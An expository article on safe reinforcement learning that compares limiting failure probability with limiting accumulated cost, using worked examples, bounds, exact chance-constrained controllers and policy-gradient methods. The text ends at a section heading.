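# Failure probability or accumulated cost: two formal targets for AI safety

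## The two targets and how they are related

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns by trial and error how to act. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and over many attempts it learns to collect as much reward as it can. Reward alone does not keep the agent safe. A robot rewarded for fast deliveries may learn to cut across a busy road, so designers add constraints. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that researchers use "safe" in four senses, but the usual set-up in recent work is to maximise reward while keeping some measure of unsafety under a limit.

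Chance plays a part in most real environments, so few policies avoid violations entirely, and the designer has to decide how to measure them. One option is the failure probability, which is the chance that an episode contains any violation of the safety constraint. Another is the accumulated cost, which is the average amount of violation per episode. The two measures can rank the same pair of policies in opposite order, although engineers often use one as a stand-in for the other.

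### The two problems in symbols

A delivery robot must cross a factory yard without entering the zone where forklifts work. The robot's *policy* is the rule, which may involve chance, for choosing an action in each state. One crossing produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps over which the designer judges safety, say 100. A *violation* is a step that the robot spends inside the forklift zone. The number of violations in a trajectory, N, is random because wheels slip and obstacles move, so violations can vary between crossings even under the same policy.

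Write R for the total reward of a trajectory, P for probability and E for the average over all the trajectories that a policy could produce. The failure-probability problem is then:

maximise E[R] subject to P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ

Here δ is the failure probability that the designer will accept. For the accumulated-cost problem, each step t carries a safety cost c_t, and C is the sum of those costs over the trajectory:

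maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

The number d is the *budget*. If each violation costs 1 and every other step costs 0, then C equals N, and the budget limits the expected number of violations.

The failure-probability limit comes from operations research. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, studied planning over time under uncertainty, where a constraint need hold only with a stated probability. Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, restricted the joint probability of several random events. A limit on a whole trajectory has this form because it covers all steps together, and control engineers call it a joint chance constraint. The accumulated-cost limit is the constraint in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which the next state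 depends only on the current state and action; the constrained version adds a cost and a budget. The usual reference for CMDPs is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which Wachi, Shen and Sui also cite in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

Both targets, the failure probability and the accumulated cost, are averages. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) presents them as two cases of one problem, in which the designer limits the average of some function of the whole trajectory. For the failure probability, that function is 1 if the trajectory contains a violation and 0 if it does not, so it stays at 1 however long the robot remains among the forklifts. For the accumulated cost, the function rises with every step the robot spends in the zone.

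Most research uses the accumulated cost. Wachi and colleagues' list of representative work has 22 entries under expected cumulative cost and four under the joint chance constraint. This is largely because a cumulative cost is convenient to work with. It is a sum over time, like reward, so methods built for reward carry over to it. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) explains that expected cost is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, so when the environment's dynamics are known, a designer can solve the whole problem as a linear program. A chance constraint depends on the entire trajectory, and the set of policies that satisfy it is generally non-convex, which makes the best one much harder to find. This difference in computational difficulty has no bearing on which quantity a designer should care about.

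Training methods for either problem often fold the constraint into the objective and put a price on unsafety. The price is the *penalty weight*, λ:

maximise E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d), or maximise E[R] − λ × (P(N ≥ 1) − δ)

A large λ favours safe behaviour and a small one favours reward. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fixed λ does not in general lead to the same solution as the constraint, and in practice the right value can be hard to find. Peng, Mu and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*, tried fixed weights in a simulated driving task. With a weight of 20, the policy was safe 100% of the time, but with a weight of 10 it was safe 0.18% of the time. Many algorithms therefore adjust λ during training, raising it while the agent is over the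 limit and lowering it while the agent is under.

### One identity and two bounds

An exact relation connects the two targets when each violation costs 1. Sort the possible trajectories into clean ones and failed ones. The clean ones add nothing to the average count, so:

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × E[N | N ≥ 1]

The last factor is the average number of violations among the trajectories that fail. The expected count is thus how often the agent fails, multiplied by how badly it fails when it does. A failed trajectory contains at least one violation and at most T, so the last factor lies between 1 and T. Multiplying by the failure probability gives:

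P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ T × P(N ≥ 1)

The lower bound on E[N] is a case of Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Let the events be violations at steps 1 through T. The probability that at least one happens is P(N ≥ 1), and the sum of their probabilities is E[N], because the expected count at each step is the probability of a violation there. The sum can exceed P(N ≥ 1) because it counts a trajectory with three violations three times. The two are equal if no trajectory can contain more than one violation. The upper bound becomes an equality when every failed trajectory is in violation at every step.

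A designer can use the bounds as two tests of a policy. Chen and colleagues express them as nested sets of policies. Every policy whose expected count is at most δ also has a failure probability of at most δ, and every policy whose failure probability is at most δ has an expected count of at most T × δ. With 100 steps and a tolerated failure probability of 5%, a policy meets the limit if its expected count is below 0.05 and exceeds it if the count is above 5. Between those values, the designer must also measure how severe the failures are to tell whether the policy meets the limit.

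Budgets used in practice are often far too large to limit the probability of failure. The experiments in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) all run for up to 1,000 steps with a budget of 25, which places no limit on failure probability because no probability exceeds 1. The paper gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode has the same mean cost, but its failure probability is 1. An algorithm that adjusts λ by comparing mean cost with the budget makes the same adjustment for both policies. This is one reason some designers use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst given fraction of episodes.

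A designer who wants a failure probability below δ can still get it by setting the budget for accumulated cost to δ, but this makes the policy more cautious than it needs to be. In the driving task of Peng and colleagues, a simulated car had to follow another as fast and as closely as possible while keeping a gap of more than 2 metres throughout 80 steps, with a probability of at least 90%. An algorithm that applied Boole's inequality and held the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.1 produced a policy that was safe 99.72% of the time and earned a reward of 31.84. Their own method stops adding pressure towards safety once the measured probability reaches 90%, and its policy was safe 90.28% of the time and earned 50.17. Excess caution explains only part of this 18-point difference, because the two algorithms also learn in different ways. The fixed penalty of 20 gave a policy that was safe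 every time and still earned 43.07, so the unneeded safety probably lowered the reward by only about 7 points in this task.

Chen and colleagues derive a general upper bound on this loss. If the agent can represent any policy, the best reward under the stricter, count-based limit falls short of the best reward under the failure-probability limit by at most δλ, where λ is the optimal penalty weight on the share of unsafe steps in the stricter problem. The loss is therefore small where safety is easy to achieve, but can be larger where safety requires giving up a lot of reward. At δ = 0 the loss disappears, because a policy that never commits a violation also has an expected violation count of zero. More generally, an agent's *regret* is how far it falls short of a reference policy, such as the best policy that obeys the same limit.

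*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm selects during learning keeps its expected cost within the budget. This probability is over the randomness in the learning process and is not a failure probability. A policy can commit violations in every episode and still keep its expected cost within the budget.

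### An example in which the rankings reverse

Suppose the delivery robot can take either of two routes across the yard, and both earn the same reward. Route A runs through a narrow passage beside the forklift zone. Nine times in ten the robot gets through without entering the zone, but one time in ten a wheel catches on a kerb inside it and the robot is stuck there for 10 steps. Route B passes close to a corner of the zone, and half the time the robot cuts across that corner for one step.

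| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability, P(N ≥ 1) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Violations in a failed crossing | 10 | 1 |
| Expected violations, E[N] | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Failure probability of at most 0.2 | satisfies it | breaks it |
| Budget of 0.6 expected violations | breaks it | satisfies it |

A limit of 0.2 on failure probability allows only route A, while a budget of 0.6 on the expected number of steps in the zone allows only route B. Route A fails a fifth as often, but its failures last ten times as long, so its expected count is twice as high. Which limit is more suitable depends on how the harm occurs. If every step in the zone is a fresh chance for a forklift to hit the robot, ten steps are about ten times as bad as one, and the expected count is the better guide. The failure probability is the better guide if the first step trips an alarm that shuts down the yard for the day,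 because the nine steps after it make no further difference.

The designer cannot avoid the choice by imposing both limits, because each route breaks one of them. Letting the robot pick a route at random doesn't help either. It would have to choose route A at least 75% of the time to keep the failure probability at 0.2 or less, but at most 20% of the time to keep the expected count at 0.6 or less.

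The same reversal appears in the average penalty. If λ is the penalty for each violation, the average is λ for route A and 0.5λ for route B. If λ is the penalty for each failed crossing, the average is 0.1λ for route A and 0.5λ for route B. A designer who finds the robot too reckless and raises λ will strengthen its preference for route B in the first case and for route A in the second.

Lu and Yi study a constraint that combines features of both targets by limiting the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, this is the failure probability. With a threshold of five violations, route A exceeds it one time in ten and route B never does, so a designer who tolerates a 5% chance of exceeding it would now have to choose route B. In this example, which event the probability refers to matters more than whether the limit is on a probability.

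### When the two targets coincide

By the identity, the failure probability equals the expected count exactly when every failed trajectory contains only one violation. Route B already has this property. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) shows how to build it into the model for any policy. Certain states are marked as error states, and the agent's control ends as soon as it reaches one. The move from an error state into an artificial final state has a cost of 1, and every other move has a cost of 0. Without discounting, a trajectory's total cost is therefore 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost is the failure probability. An algorithm designed for accumulated cost can then limit the failure probability directly.

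Their motivating case is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure passes some threshold. An explosion is an *irreversible catastrophe*, a violation whose harm no later action can undo, so it makes sense to stop counting after the first one. Other violations are reversible. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a plane crash with a building that warms to 26 °C in summer when its target is 23 °C. The building can cool down and then overheat again, and a designer may well want to count every hour it is too warm.

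The match between the two targets depends on counting the cost of a failure only once. Suppose the delivery robot can fall into a loading pit from which it cannot climb out, and the model adds a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe state, as one of the common formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues does. A fall at step 1 of 100 then costs 100 and a fall at step 91 costs 10, although the robot is lost in both cases. A policy with a 2% chance of falling at step 1 has an expected cost of 2.0, while a policy with a 10% chance of falling at step 91 has an expected cost of 1.0. Minimising accumulated cost therefore selects the second policy, which is five times as likely to lose the robot.

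The agent can therefore meet its budget by delaying falls rather than preventing them. If it postpones a fall from step 91 to step 96, the cost halves but the failure probability stays the same. A discount factor below 1 gives later steps less weight, so delaying a fall lowers its cost even when the model counts the fall only once.

When failure is permanent, the mismatch is easy to fix. Schmid, Miller and colleagues note that if the robot can never leave the unsafe state, checking the last step of the trajectory is enough, because a robot that is safe at the end was safe all along. Counting the cost only once, either at the end or on entry to the unsafe state, makes the accumulated cost equal to the failure probability again. If the agent can recover, the designer needs one extra bit of state, a safety flag that records whether the trajectory has been safe so far.

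### Limits at each step

Both targets cover the whole trajectory. A third type of constraint limits the expected cost at each step separately. If a violation costs 1, the expected cost at a step is the probability of a violation at that step, so this constraint is easy to mistake for the joint chance constraint. The survey by Wachi and colleagues distinguishes the two, defining the joint constraint as a limit on the probability that the agent is in an unsafe state at one or more steps.

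Suppose the delivery robot has at most a 1% chance of being in the forklift zone at any given step. Over 100 steps the expected number of violations is then at most 1, but the failure probability can vary widely depending on how the risks at different steps overlap. If the risk is 1% at every step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If all the risk comes from a single fault that puts the robot in the zone for the entire crossing, the chance is 1%. The expected count is 1 in both cases. A per-step limit therefore controls the accumulated cost by addition, but controls the failure probability only through Boole's inequality, which bounds it by the sum of the per-step risks. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 5% over 100 steps this way, a designer who knows nothing about how the risks overlap has to hold each step to 0.05%.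 Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, describe such approximations as conservative, especially over long horizons.

The strictest per-step limits in the survey require the cost at every step to stay below a threshold with probability 1. Some let the threshold change from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road. At probability 1, per-step and joint limits are equivalent, because if each of a finite number of steps is certain to be safe, the whole trajectory is too.

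A budget for the whole trajectory does not set a limit of this kind. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy can stay within its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. It proposes checking each action, just before the agent takes it, against a threshold that depends on how much of the budget and how many steps remain. Wachi and colleagues similarly rewrite a cumulative budget as a series of per-step limits. These limits depend on how much of the budget the policy has already used, so a designer could not fix them in advance.

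Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues explain that per-step limits remain popular for systems that run without a fixed end because, under mild assumptions, a randomly disturbed system has zero probability of staying safe forever. Over an endless run, no policy could satisfy a joint limit, and a steady risk of 1% per step would exhaust any undiscounted budget. For tasks that do end, they argue that a guarantee on the entire trajectory is generally more meaningful. Such a guarantee needs a stated horizon, since an independent risk of 1% per step gives a failure probability of about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100.

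## An optimal controller that limits failure probability

For many years control engineers replaced a limit on failure probability with a limit on the sum of the per-step risks. Schmid and colleagues solve the original problem without that approximation. Their controller minimises an operating cost, such as fuel or distance from a target, while keeping the probability that the whole trajectory is safe at or above a level α, so the failure probability is at most 1 − α. The resulting policy takes safety into account until the first violation, and then minimises only the operating cost.

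### Two gates

A small example shows why. A robot passes two gates in turn. At each gate it can take a shortcut, which earns a reward of 1 but has a 10% chance of causing a violation, or go the long way round, which earns nothing and carries no risk. The robot receives the shortcut's reward even if the shortcut causes a violation. The designer sets the penalty weight at 10.5.

If the designer applies the penalty to every violation, each shortcut is worth 1 − 0.1 × 10.5 = −0.05, and the robot takes neither.

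Now suppose the designer applies the penalty once to any trajectory that fails, however many violations it contains. If the robot reaches the second gate without a violation, the shortcut there still has an expected value of −0.05, so the robot skips it. If the robot has already failed, another violation adds no penalty, so the second shortcut is worth the full 1. This raises the expected value of the first shortcut to 1 + 0.1 × (−10.5 + 1) = 0.05, and the robot takes it.

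The robot fails 10% of the time and earns 1.1 on average. A robot that took only the second shortcut would fail just as often and earn 1.0. The additional 0.1 comes entirely from trajectories that have already failed. A designer who instead limited the failure probability to at most 10% and solved the problem exactly would get the same behaviour, because no policy within that limit can earn more than 1.1 on average. The unusual penalty of 10.5 is therefore not the cause.

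The effect grows with the length of the task. If ten more gates follow the first, a failure at the first gate lets the robot take the other ten shortcuts without further penalty, so it takes the first shortcut at any penalty below 20. If the penalty applies to every violation, a penalty just above 10 deters the robot however many gates there are.

### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

Dynamic programming solves a control problem backwards. It finds the best action in every possible state at the last step, records the value of each state, and uses those values to find the best actions one step earlier, repeating until it reaches the first step. This works when the objective is a sum of terms that each depend only on the current state and action, because the current state then contains everything about the past that matters for the next choice.

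A penalty for each violation fits this pattern, but a single penalty for a failed trajectory does not, because two robots in the same place at the second gate should act differently if only one has already failed. The single penalty depends on a product with one factor per step, equal to 1 if the step was safe and 0 otherwise. The controller knows the product only at the end, but every earlier action affects it.

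Schmid and colleagues repair this by adding a safety flag, b, to the state. The flag starts at 1, stays there as long as the trajectory is safe, and drops to 0 for good at the first violation. Its final value equals the product, so its average over trajectories is the probability of safety. The backward calculation then needs only the current state and the flag:

value at the end = final operating cost − λ × b

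value at an earlier step = the lowest achievable sum of operating cost now and expected value at the next step

The flag at most doubles the number of states, and the added states require little extra computation. Once b is 0, no action can recover the reward λ for staying safe, so the best policy is the one with the lowest operating cost. That policy is the same for every λ, so the computer needs to find it only once.

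### Finding the penalty weight

The designer specifies α, and the algorithm has to find the λ that goes with it. As λ rises, neither the safety nor the operating cost of the optimal policy ever falls, as Schmid and colleagues prove, so the algorithm can search by bisection. It first checks the two extremes. If the cheapest policy is already safe enough, the problem is solved, and if the safest policy is not safe enough, the problem has no solution. Otherwise the right λ lies between 0 and

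(cost of the safest policy − cost of the cheapest) / (safety of the safest policy − α)

In each round, the algorithm tries the midpoint of the interval as λ. The midpoint becomes the new lower end if the optimal policy for that λ is too risky, and the new upper end otherwise. Each round at least halves the guaranteed bound on how far the result is from the lowest possible cost. In one test, the algorithm brought this bound down to a millionth in 20 rounds.

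Sometimes no λ gives exactly the allowed failure probability. Suppose the robot at the two gates may fail at most 5% of the time. If λ is above 11, it refuses every shortcut and never fails, but if λ is just below 11, it takes the first shortcut and fails 10% of the time. At exactly 11 the two policies are equally good, and the optimal solution is to choose between them by tossing a coin before setting out, then follow the chosen policy for the whole trip. The robot then fails 5% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.55.

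An optimal controller never needs to randomize between more than two deterministic policies. Each deterministic policy has an average cost and a probability of safety, so it is a point on a two-dimensional chart. Choosing a policy at random at the start gives a weighted average of these points, and every point on the edge of the region these averages fill lies on a line between two deterministic policies. If the safer policy has safety probability V₂ and the lower-cost one has V₁, the controller picks the safer one with probability (α − V₁) / (V₂ − V₁) to achieve safety probability α. In some problems the edge is curved everywhere, and then a single deterministic policy is optimal.

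*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) replaces the bisection with two linear programs and obtains an exact optimum for problems with finitely many states and actions. In one example, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target within 15 steps with a probability of at least 60%, so failure means not reaching the target in time. One of the two policies succeeded 64.04% of the time at a cost of 13.57, and the other succeeded 51.72% of the time at a cost of 10.45. Choosing the first with a probability of about 67%, and the second otherwise, gave a success rate of 60.00% at a cost of 12.55.

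A reasonable objection to such a lottery is that the limit holds before the draw but not necessarily after it. In about a third of episodes, this vehicle follows a policy that fails 48% of the time, although the designer asked for at most 40%. A designer who finds this unacceptable can use the safer policy every time, which in this case raises the cost by about 8%.

It also matters that the draw happens once, at the start. In *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) study tasks with no time limit and construct an example in which a robot can either wait or attempt to reach its goal. With one choice of numbers, each attempt succeeds 9% of the time, ends in disaster 1% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, so a robot that keeps trying has a 90% chance of eventually succeeding and a 10% chance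 of failing. Suppose the limit on failure is 9%. A robot that draws afresh at every step, with the same odds each time, will keep making attempts until it succeeds or fails, however small the odds of an attempt. It therefore fails 10% of the time, and can stay within the limit only by waiting forever. A robot that draws once at the start, with a 90% chance of trying until it succeeds or fails and a 10% chance of waiting forever, fails 9% of the time and reaches the goal 81% of the time. As disasters become rarer, the gap between the two robots' chances of reaching the goal within the limit approaches 100 percentage points.

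### The numerical example

Schmid and colleagues test their controller on a simulated vehicle that moves 3 units per step in a direction the controller chooses, while random disturbances push it off course by about 2 units along each axis. The map is a square 50 units wide, centred on the origin. The vehicle starts at (13, 13), and its operating cost at each step is the square of its distance from the origin. It has to stay out of a forbidden area for 20 steps with a probability of 0.9. To make the calculation finite, they divide the map into a 50 × 50 grid of cells and allow eight directions of travel.

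The group compared its single-penalty controller with an earlier method by Ono and colleagues, designed for space robots, which relies on Boole's inequality and therefore adds the penalty λ for every step in the forbidden area. The group tuned both controllers until each was safe with a probability of 0.9, which required a λ of 12,645 for the single penalty and 8,205 for the per-step penalty. Over 150 simulated runs, the average cost was 7,260 with the single penalty and 7,580 with the per-step penalty.

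The 4% saving comes from what happens after a violation. The controller that is penalized at each step leaves the forbidden area as fast as it can. The controller with the safety flag is penalized only for the first violation, so once it has entered the area it keeps crossing, because the direct route has a lower cost. It is the better controller by the stated objective, but a designer who cares how long the vehicle spends in the forbidden area would probably prefer the other one.

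In this test both controllers had the same true probability of safety, so the comparison doesn't measure the excess caution from using Boole's inequality to measure safety. A second layout separates this excess caution from the effect of penalizing each step. Its forbidden area covers the middle of the map, where operating costs are lowest, and the required probability of safety is only 0.1.

| Charge for unsafety | How the designer measures safety | Average cost |
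|---|---|---|
| Per unsafe step | Boole's inequality | 4,113 |
| Per unsafe step | Exactly | 3,330 |
| Once per failed trajectory | Exactly | 1,522 |

Measuring safety exactly lowers the cost by 783, and applying the penalty only once lowers it by a further 1,808. A required safety of 0.1 is an extreme case, but the difference is still large at 0.6, where the cost is 5,822 with Ono and colleagues' method and 4,122 with the exact method.

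The difference shrinks as the required safety approaches 1, provided that the system can be that safe. It also shrank in Peng and colleagues' driving task. When the car had to be safe 90% of the time, a predictive controller based on Boole's inequality scored 43.50, against 50.17 for their direct method. When the requirement was 99.9%, the scores were 42.15 and 44.04. The approximation may therefore lower performance only slightly when the limit on failure is very small. Where some risk is unavoidable, the approximation can rule out every policy, as it did in a fishery example that Schmid and colleagues solved exactly with a required safety of 0.75.

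### Why engineers still use Boole's inequality

Recent work still uses the approximation, mostly for speed. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, study controllers that make a new plan at every step and carry out only its first action. Such a controller has to solve each planning problem quickly. Calculating a joint probability exactly requires a high-dimensional integral, whereas Boole's inequality splits the constraint into separate ones, each with a simple formula if the disturbances are normally distributed.

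The designer must then divide the permitted risk among the separate constraints. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg let the optimiser choose the division, so that it can allow more risk where greater safety would worsen the objective most. *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026) divides the risk equally among the constraints that apply at the same moment. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) also uses Boole's inequality to approximate a joint constraint. A better division reduces the excess caution but can't eliminate it, because a trajectory can still contain several violations.

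The exact method is impractical for a system with many state variables, such as a robot arm with a dozen, because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. The grid also introduces errors. In another task from the 2024 paper by Schmid and colleagues, a policy that was safe 90.00% of the time on the grid was safe 86.35% of the time in a simulation with continuous movement.

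*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) avoids both the grid and Boole's inequality by training neural networks to estimate the values. It adds a second flag that equals 1 only at the step of the first violation. The expected sum of this flag over all steps is the failure probability, so the method also works for tasks without a fixed end. A solution exists only if the chance of a first violation falls quickly enough over time, for example because the disturbances weaken as the system settles.

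The simulated vehicle had to get around a rectangular obstacle with at most a 0.1 probability of hitting it. In 200 runs from one starting point, the learned controller hit the obstacle 4.5% of the time, at an average cost of 528.3. A predictive controller that planned against 25 random samples of the disturbances hit it 17% of the time, at a cost of 672.0. The learned controller stayed within the limit from 168 of 185 starting points, but from the worst one it hit the obstacle in 71% of runs.

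Part of its low cost has the same source as in the ETH example. Once the vehicle has touched the obstacle, it takes the shortest path to its destination, which leads through the obstacle. Cordiano and colleagues point out that this is optimal under the constraint. If the obstacle were a wall, a real vehicle could not take that path and would not achieve the lower cost found in the simulation.

### "Controversial" policies

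Schmid and colleagues warn that optimal policies under a joint chance constraint can be "controversial" for many applications. One reason is that the controller can become careless after a violation. Another is that it may fail on purpose. If every safe action has a high cost, the controller can lower its total cost by committing a violation that the limit permits.

A one-step example from Schmid, Miller and colleagues shows this. The controller must be safe with probability at least 0.25. It can choose between a first action that costs nothing and always fails, and a second that costs 1 and is safe half the time. Always choosing the second action would give a safety probability of 0.5 at a cost of 1. The optimal policy chooses it only half the time and deliberately fails otherwise. This reduces the expected cost to 0.5 but uses all of the permitted failure probability, leaving the safety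 probability at exactly 0.25.

In the fishery example, a manager sets the fishing effort over 100 steps and must keep the stock above 13 units with a probability of at least 0.75. Below that level, the stock has almost no chance of recovering, even if all fishing stops. The controller with a single charge fishes hard early on and tries to catch whatever is left when the stock is in serious danger. The controller with a charge per step fishes less for most of the period, because an early collapse would incur many charges, and then deliberately crashes the stock near the end. The single-charge controller catches more, 130.13 units against 121.69, and both meet the safety constraint with a probability of 75%. Neither controller tries to preserve the stock beyond what the constraint requires.

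Reinforcement learning agents sometimes break constraints early in training because they have not learned the long-term consequences, and they stop as they improve. More training would not help here, because the optimal policy includes the deliberate violations. Schmid and colleagues conclude that their formulation suits tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, repeat very many times, and have constraints that no longer matter once the system has broken them. A production line that discards a spoiled batch might qualify, but the fishery does not because nobody can reset it.

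### Remedies and what they give up

One remedy is to end the episode at the first violation. In the two-gate example, failing at the first gate would no longer let the robot take the second shortcut without penalty, so the first shortcut is worth 1 + 0.1 × (−10.5) = −0.05 and the robot doesn't take it. The safety flag also becomes unnecessary, as Omidi and colleagues note. But the designer loses any useful work the system could do after a violation. The controller also learns nothing about how to recover, even though in practice something has to get a robot out of a forklift zone once it has entered.

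Ending the episode at failure can also create an incentive to fail. Suppose the robot has to pay a toll of 2 at the second gate. Failing at the first gate now saves it the toll, so the first shortcut is worth 1 + 0.1 × (−10.5 + 2) = 0.15, and the robot takes it again. To prevent this, the model has to include the full cost of stopping early, or the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the saving.

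Another remedy is to let the episode continue and penalize later violations too. If the penalty is 10.5 for the first violation and more than 5 for each later one, the robot does not take the first shortcut. If the penalty for each later violation is more than 10, the robot also would not take the second shortcut after failing at the first. The designer must then set two penalties, and the controller no longer achieves the lowest operating cost for a given failure probability. If the two penalties are equal, the objective is again a fixed penalty per violation, which had a 4% higher cost in the vehicle example and led to the late collapse in the fishery. Schmid and colleagues doubt that a constant penalty for every unsafe step produces sensible behaviour in general.

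A designer can also fix in advance what the controller does once the flag drops, for example by making it leave the forbidden area by the shortest route. This doesn't affect the failure probability, because the trajectory has already failed. The controller can no longer lower its cost by ignoring the forbidden area after a failure, and if the optimiser takes the fixed response into account, that lower cost is no longer a reason to fail.

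To prevent deliberate failure, Schmid, Miller and colleagues propose minimising the operating cost of safe trajectories only. They argue that a crashed quadcopter's battery use is irrelevant. But if the optimiser ignored only the cost of failed trajectories, a controller could crash on purpose once a trajectory's cost became high, so that the cost no longer counted. Their method therefore also lets the optimiser disregard high-cost safe trajectories, which then count towards neither the cost nor the required safety.

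They tested this on a delivery robot that needed a 0.6 probability of reaching a target within 15 steps without entering an unsafe area. Under the standard formulation, the robot often stayed near its starting point instead of attempting the delivery. In the simplest of four layouts, its failed trajectories had an average cost of 0.96, and its successful ones 16.38. The new objective raised the average for failed trajectories to 6.85, because the robot now failed while attempting the delivery. It also lowered the cost of successful trajectories in all four layouts, by between 1% and 24%.

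This controller has a higher average cost over all trajectories, by between 1% and 27% in these experiments. It also has to track the cost accumulated so far, which multiplied the number of grid states by 225. The objective no longer counts the cost of failed trajectories, so it places no limit on that cost. This is acceptable if the system is destroyed when it fails, but not if it can go on to do further damage.

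## Navigation, lunar landing and flying robots trained under each target

The controllers in the previous section start from a model of how the system moves. A reinforcement learning agent usually has no such model and must learn from sampled trajectories, so a target is useful only if it gives the agent enough feedback. Accumulated cost gives feedback at every step, while failure probability gives one yes-or-no result per trajectory. Wachi and colleagues note that most earlier work uses approximations or extra assumptions instead of tackling failure probability directly.

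### A gradient for failure probability

In most modern agents the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, θ. A policy-gradient method runs the policy, estimates which change in θ would raise expected reward fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. To limit failure probability in the same way, it also needs the direction that raises the probability of a safe trajectory. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presented what it describes as the first explicit formula, and Chen and colleagues build on it:

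gradient of P(safe) = E[G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

G is 1 if every step of the trajectory is safe and 0 otherwise. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move θ to make the action taken at step t more likely. The formula requires no model of the environment. A trajectory's probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ.

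The agent learns about safety only from safe trajectories, by making every action it took in them more likely. Failures still become rarer, because the probabilities of the actions in any state add up to 1, so raising some lowers the others.

An estimate of the safety gradient from a single trajectory is very noisy. At an independent risk of 1% per step, more than 99% of 500-step trajectories fail and contribute nothing to the gradient. Safe trajectories are not very informative either, because every action gets the same credit, whether it avoided a collision or made no difference. The reward gradient is less noisy because it credits each action only with the rewards that follow it.

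Chen and colleagues' second version, an "actor-critic" method, gives each step its own weight in place of G:

weight at step t = (1 if safe up to step t, otherwise 0) × P(safe for the rest of the episode | sₜ, aₜ)

A learned function called the critic estimates the probability in this formula. The agent can now learn about its earlier actions even from a trajectory that fails at step 91, and an action that leaves a 95% chance of finishing safely gets more credit than one that leaves a 30% chance. Chen and colleagues prove that these weights vary less than the original ones. Their proof leaves out the ∇ log π term, so they present the claim that the full gradient is also less noisy as an intuition, which their experiments support. However, an inaccurate critic biases the gradient.

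The weight falls to zero at the first violation, so from then on only reward shapes the agent's actions, as with the optimal controllers that became careless after failing. But these agents have no safety flag, so they can become careless only where the state itself shows a violation, such as inside an obstacle. Elsewhere, an agent has to act the same way whether or not it has already failed.

The algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ after every episode. If the required safety is 95%, a safe episode lowers λ by 0.05 times a fixed step size and a failed one raises it by 0.95 times that step size, so λ settles when one episode in 20 fails. Chen and colleagues prove that if the policy is almost fully optimised between adjustments of λ, the policies produced during training meet the safety requirement on average in the long run, though individual policies can still violate it. In the experiments,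 they take only one optimisation step between adjustments.

### The reward lost to a strict budget

A designer could avoid this noisy gradient by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to δ instead. Chen and colleagues' bound on the reward that this gives up is their Theorem 1. For an episode with T + 1 states, it is:

R_count ≤ R_fail ≤ R_count + λδT/(T + 1)

R_count is the highest expected reward under the count limit, and R_fail is the highest under the failure-probability limit. In the count-limited problem, λ is the optimal penalty weight on the share of unsafe steps.

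The left-hand inequality holds because every policy that meets the count limit also meets the failure limit. The other inequality follows from a looser count limit. A policy that fails with probability at most δ is in violation for at most a share δ of its steps on average, so R_fail cannot exceed the best reward under that looser limit. Moving from the strict limit to the loose one raises the permitted share of unsafe steps from δ/(T + 1) to δ, an increase of δT/(T + 1). Each unit of this increase adds at most λ to the reward. If allowing one more percentage point of unsafe steps could add at most 0.2 to the reward, λ would be 20. At δ = 0.05, the strict limit would then lower the reward by at most about 1.

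The accumulated cost target is therefore stricter than the failure probability target when its budget is δ unsafe steps, and looser when its budget is δ(T + 1).

The theorem compares the best possible policies and doesn't show which policies training will find. λ depends on δ, so a smaller δ may not shrink the bound much if safety becomes very difficult to achieve.

### Navigation and lunar landing

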